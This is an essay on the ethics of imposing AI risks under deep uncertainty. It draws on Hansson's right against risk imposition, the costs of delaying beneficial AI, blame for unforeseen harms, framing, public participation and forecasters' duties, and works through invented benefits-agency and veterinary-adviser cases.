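Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity leaves out some things that matter morally, even when analysts know the probability. Suppose a government must expose either one person to a 90 per cent chance of death or each of 100 people to a 1 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would expose the one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, which gives this example, points out that this rule leaves no room for a common idea of fairness.

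Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, although strong enough reasons can override it. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Anyone who imposes a risk must therefore justify it to each person exposed, and can't do so just by pointing to larger gains for other people. Ethics committees apply a similar standard to medical trials, where the benefits to each patient should outweigh the risks to that patient.

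Suppose AI agents would speed up a million benefit claims but wrongly stop 5,000 of them. If the errors fall at random, each claimant has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing payments, and most might reasonably accept that risk for faster payment. But if the errors all fall on 20,000 people with irregular incomes, each has a 25 per cent chance, and the agency could hardly justify the system to them.

Under deep uncertainty, the agency may not know that this group exists. Every claimant then appears to have the same 0.5 per cent chance, and the system looks fairer than it is. An agency that wanted to use Hansson's standard as an excuse could avoid finding out who was at risk. The standard should therefore also require agencies to look for such groups, both before the system is introduced and while it is in use.

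Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a procedure that can begin without any probabilities. The analyst classifies the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looks for morally problematic combinations of these roles. For the benefits system, the result might look like this:

| Group | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
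| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | Yes | Yes, if payments come sooner | No |
| Caseworkers | Yes, through their jobs | Perhaps, through less routine work | No |
| Ministers | Only politically | Yes, through lower costs | Yes |
| The company selling the agents | Financially | Yes, through sales | In part, through the design |

The ministers make the decision and benefit from it, while claimants, who had no say, are harmed if their payments are wrongly stopped. This is a good reason to give claimants a say or a right of appeal, though it doesn't prove that the ministers will choose badly.

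Hansson's critics object that a right against risk would forbid ordinary activities. If I have a right that you do nothing to raise my chance of death, you can't drive in my town. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't help, because any resident could veto any driver. No company could sell a new medicine or open a new factory either.

One reply is that only risks above some threshold violate the right. The philosopher Robert Nozick found this hard to defend, because in the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. It is odd to set a minimum for possible harms if there is none for harms that are certain. Another reply is that people may impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both replies and concludes that the objection looks fatal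 unless someone can explain which level of risk matters morally. For AI, even a good explanation might not help, because nobody can compare an unknown probability with a threshold.

Hansson answers that people may impose risks on each other as part of a fair exchange. You may expose me to the risk of your driving because I may expose you to the risk of mine, and people can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. This would allow most ordinary innovation, since people accept small risks from many products and gain from many others.

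The exchange is more one-sided with AI, because a few companies create risks for nearly everyone else. A translator can't impose a comparable risk on OpenAI. She may still gain as a patient or a customer, but if every advantage of living in an innovative society counts as her benefit, Hansson's standard will permit almost any risk. The standard is useful only if developers have to show that the benefits will plausibly reach the people they put at risk, or compensate those who don't benefit.

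*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a test that fits unmeasured risks better. For harms that people can repair, it is wrong to risk more harm than they could realistically put right. Suppose the benefits agency can reopen 500 wrongly stopped claims a week and thinks nobody should wait more than four weeks. It can then repair 2,000 mistakes in time, so it should let the agents decide at most 2,000 claims before someone checks the results, in case every decision is wrong. The agency can apply this limit without knowing how likely the agents are to fail. Risks to life need a different rule because nobody can repair a death.

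John Rawls and John Harsanyi both tried to settle what is fair by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls assumed that people wouldn't know their odds of ending up in each position, and concluded that they would choose the society whose worst position is best. Harsanyi assumed that each person would have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest expected value. Their disagreement is the same as the one between maximin and expected value, so the thought experiment can't settle which rule to use for AI.

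### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also harm people. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) lists benefits that waiting could postpone, including earlier warnings of epidemics and faster drug discovery. It also mentions a model that predicted breast cancer from scans better than radiologists did.

Suppose a health service can start using such a model now or test it for a year first. If the model works, starting now saves 200 lives during that year. If it has a hidden fault that the trial would reveal, starting now costs 1,000 lives before anyone notices. With *p* as the probability of a fault, the trial saves lives on balance if

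1,000*p* > 200(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. At 5 per cent, waiting for the trial would cost an average of 140 lives.

Officials probably pay too little attention to such losses. If a faulty model misses a tumour, the patient's family may learn of it and sue, but a family whose relative died during the trial year may never know that the model could have saved her. The precautionary principle can make this neglect worse if officials apply it to the new technology but not to the delay.

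However, the 200 lives are as much a forecast as the 1,000, so people who want faster AI development can't treat its benefits as certain and dismiss its dangers as speculation. Losses can also differ in how long they last. If people will use AI for centuries, a year's delay postpones the benefits by a year, but a permanent catastrophe would destroy them all. This is a reason for caution about systems that could cause such a catastrophe, but hardly about software for reading scans. The delay would still do harm, since the loss is also permanent for patients who die during that year.

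A health service may be able to use the model while testing it. During the trial, the model could read every scan alongside a radiologist, which would save some of the 200 lives and still reveal many faults.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

If AI does harm that nobody expected, the developer may claim that it isn't responsible. The argument is as follows.

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it.
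2. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can foresee some of the harms that AI will do.

Therefore nobody deserves blame for those harms.

The premise about blame is reasonable. We don't blame a host whose guest reacts badly to a food that nobody knew could be dangerous. But whether someone could have foreseen a harm depends on how we describe the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who throws a brick from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. The thrower can't foresee who will be underneath, but anyone can foresee that bricks falling on a street may hurt people. A developer who knows that a system is unpredictable can likewise foresee that it may do harm of some kind.

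This reply goes too far if it implies that foreseeing some kind of harm is enough for blame. Car makers know that their cars will be involved in fatal accidents, but we don't blame them for all of those accidents. We need to ask what a developer with such vague knowledge should have done.

In an invented case, a company sells a general-purpose language model, and a software firm turns it into an adviser for vets, who have not used AI before. Soon most vets in a farming region rely on it. Its advice on treating worms in sheep is good for each flock, but it recommends the same drug to nearly everyone, whereas without it the vets would have used several. Three years later, worms across the region are resistant to the drug, and farmers lose thousands of lambs.

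| Description of the harm | Who could have foreseen it? |
| --- | --- |
| Worms in this region will resist this drug within three years | Probably nobody |
| Heavy use of one drug can breed resistance | Any vet |
| A shared adviser can make many vets' choices alike | The software firm, and perhaps the model company |
| The adviser may do some kind of harm | Everyone |

Each vet knew about resistance but saw only a few farms. The software firm could see all the advice but may have had no one who knew about worms. The model company didn't know that vets were using its product. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

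The software firm has the weakest excuse, because it entered a profession it hadn't studied. It could have asked a few vets what might go wrong if every vet followed the same advice, and with almost no effort it could have counted how often its adviser recommended each drug. The vets deserve less blame, unless they stopped using their own judgement altogether. The model company's main duty was to tell its customers what its tests had and hadn't covered.

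So a developer that can foresee harm only in general terms is obliged to look for problems, limit the damage and be able to withdraw the product, but not to prevent every particular harm, which would be impossible. Without a duty to look, firms that never investigated could always say they hadn't known. Gabriel and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought our knowledge must be "commensurate with the causal scale of our actions". By that standard, a firm that advises a whole profession has to investigate more than a single vet does.

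Some of this investigation has to happen after release. Before airbags became common in cars around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones that represented infants and pregnant women. Airbags still injured many people, mostly slightly, and engineers greatly reduced these injuries by studying real accidents. Tests can also miss faults in AI. If an AI adviser for vets makes a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 uses, a firm that tests it 1,000 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake. If vets then use it 200,000 times a year, it will make about 100. The firm could reasonably miss the fault in testing, but not after a year of properly monitored use.

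A careful firm may still cause harm, and whether it should pay is a separate question from whether it deserves blame, since the farmers have lost their lambs either way. Strict liability makes a firm pay for damage even if it wasn't careless, on the grounds that it chose to take the risk and profits from it. This gives firms a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. But insurers will struggle to price harms whose odds nobody knows, and some firms may stop selling useful products to small professions.

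### Who frames the decision

Someone has to describe a decision before anyone can weigh risks against delays. This is called framing, and Nordström distinguishes a strict sense of the word from a wide one. In the strict sense, framing a choice means picking one of several logically equivalent descriptions of it. For example, an agency can say that its agents decide 97 per cent of a million claims correctly, or that they get 30,000 wrong, and the public may react very differently.

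In the wide sense, framing is how people make sense of a situation and decide what the problem is. Officials who ask how AI could make a benefits office more efficient have already assumed that AI is part of the answer. If they asked instead why payments are late, they might find that a shorter form would be enough to fix the problem.

Frames in the wide sense also influence regulation. To people who see AI as just mathematics, regulating it sounds like banning multiplication. Legislators who see it as a tool will regulate particular uses, as San Francisco did with face recognition. Those who see it as a general technology may want rules for every system, such as a requirement that it can explain its decisions.

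Nordström worries that industry has too much power over how AI is framed. Companies lobby governments, and almost half the representatives on the European Union's expert group on AI came from industry. She thinks companies portray AI as unavoidable and necessary for economic growth, with harms that society can manage. Even the phrase "AI solutions", which the expert group used, suggests that there is a problem and that AI will solve it.

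She points out that regulators have been much more cautious about genetically modified organisms than about AI, whatever the potential benefits of those organisms. She speculates that opponents of genetic modification made its risks seem serious, while warnings about AI sounded like science fiction. The comparison suggests that framing affects policy, but it doesn't show which framing is right, since regulators may have been too cautious about genetic modification.

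Excluding companies from such groups wouldn't make the framing neutral, and governments would lose people who know the systems well. Warnings about a product's dangers can also benefit the company that makes it, because they make the product sound powerful. A better safeguard would be for a ministry to write at least two descriptions of a problem, one of which doesn't mention AI, before it considers any product.

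### Who decides when values conflict

People can agree on the frame and the facts and still disagree about what matters. Van de Poel (2025) notes that governments weighing health against the economy may be unsure whether to seek the greatest good for the greatest number or how much weight to give individual rights. Whittlestone and Clarke expect similar disagreements about AI. People who care most about total well-being will accept more inequality for growth than people who care most about equality, and younger people may be more willing to give up privacy.

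Since nobody can resolve all such disagreements, Whittlestone and Clarke suggest focusing on a legitimate process. They cite work on public health according to which a legitimate process must be open to public scrutiny, revision and appeal. They recommend more public participation. The best evidence for it comes from climate policy, where it has led to more engagement, better understanding and better decisions.

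Participation doesn't guarantee that the public will have a consistent preference. Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether to use AI agents for benefit claims.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayers | Proceed | Deploy in stages | Halt |
| Caseworkers | Deploy in stages | Halt | Proceed |
| Claimants | Halt | Proceed | Deploy in stages |

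The claimants rank staged deployment last because they want the same rules for everyone. Two of the three groups prefer proceeding to staged deployment, two prefer staged deployment to halting, and two prefer halting to proceeding. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third option always wins. The chair can therefore choose the result, which is another reason to make the process open to scrutiny.

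A panel may also leave out the people most at risk. If organisers choose 100 citizens at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that they will include nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. To guarantee that such a group is included, they would need to invite its members deliberately, but they can only do so if they know the group is at risk. Panels also usually exclude people in other countries, even when a model will affect them.

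The evidence from climate policy may not fully apply to AI. Climate panels can hear from scientists who agree on the basic facts, but a panel on AI would hear experts disagree about whether a machine will be able to do most jobs in five years or in fifty. Its members could end up trusting whoever spoke most confidently.

Whittlestone and Clarke accept that decision-makers must combine public views with expert analysis. One way to do this is to let the public answer the questions on which experts have no special authority. A public panel could decide, for example, how many days of late payment are as bad as one wrongly stopped claim. Officials could then use that answer with whatever range of probabilities the experts provide.

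A more serious difficulty is that technology companies make many of the important decisions. A panel can advise a ministry on whether to buy AI agents but has no say in how a company trains them. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest requiring companies to be more transparent, putting public pressure on them and hiring more technical experts in government. Companies would still make the decisions, but these measures would help outsiders criticise those decisions.

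### What forecasters owe the public

Ministers and citizens' panels depend on people who claim to know where AI is going. When those people are wrong, others often suffer the consequences. If an expert wrongly announces that translators will have no work by 2030, a student may needlessly give up her training.

Honest forecasters should therefore say exactly what they expect to happen, under what conditions, and how wide their range of dates is. A newspaper that reported only Daniel Kokotajlo's date of 2030, for example, would mislead readers, because his range extends beyond 2050. Forecasters should also say whether a probability comes from data or is mostly a hunch, disclose any financial interest in being believed, and publish how their past predictions turned out. Lazar complains that few futurists hold themselves to account this way, though the AI Futures Project has since graded its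 own scenario.

Exaggerating the risk of a catastrophe can make warnings less credible, though someone who fears the catastrophe may feel justified in doing so because admitting doubt could make people complacent. Suppose forecasters who believe the chance is 10 per cent start saying it is 50. Once listeners notice, they can't tell these forecasters from those who really believe it is 50 per cent, and they may ignore both.

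Officials may also use a forecaster's doubts as an excuse to do nothing. Forecasters can make this harder by saying which decisions their doubts affect and which precautions are worth taking despite those doubts.
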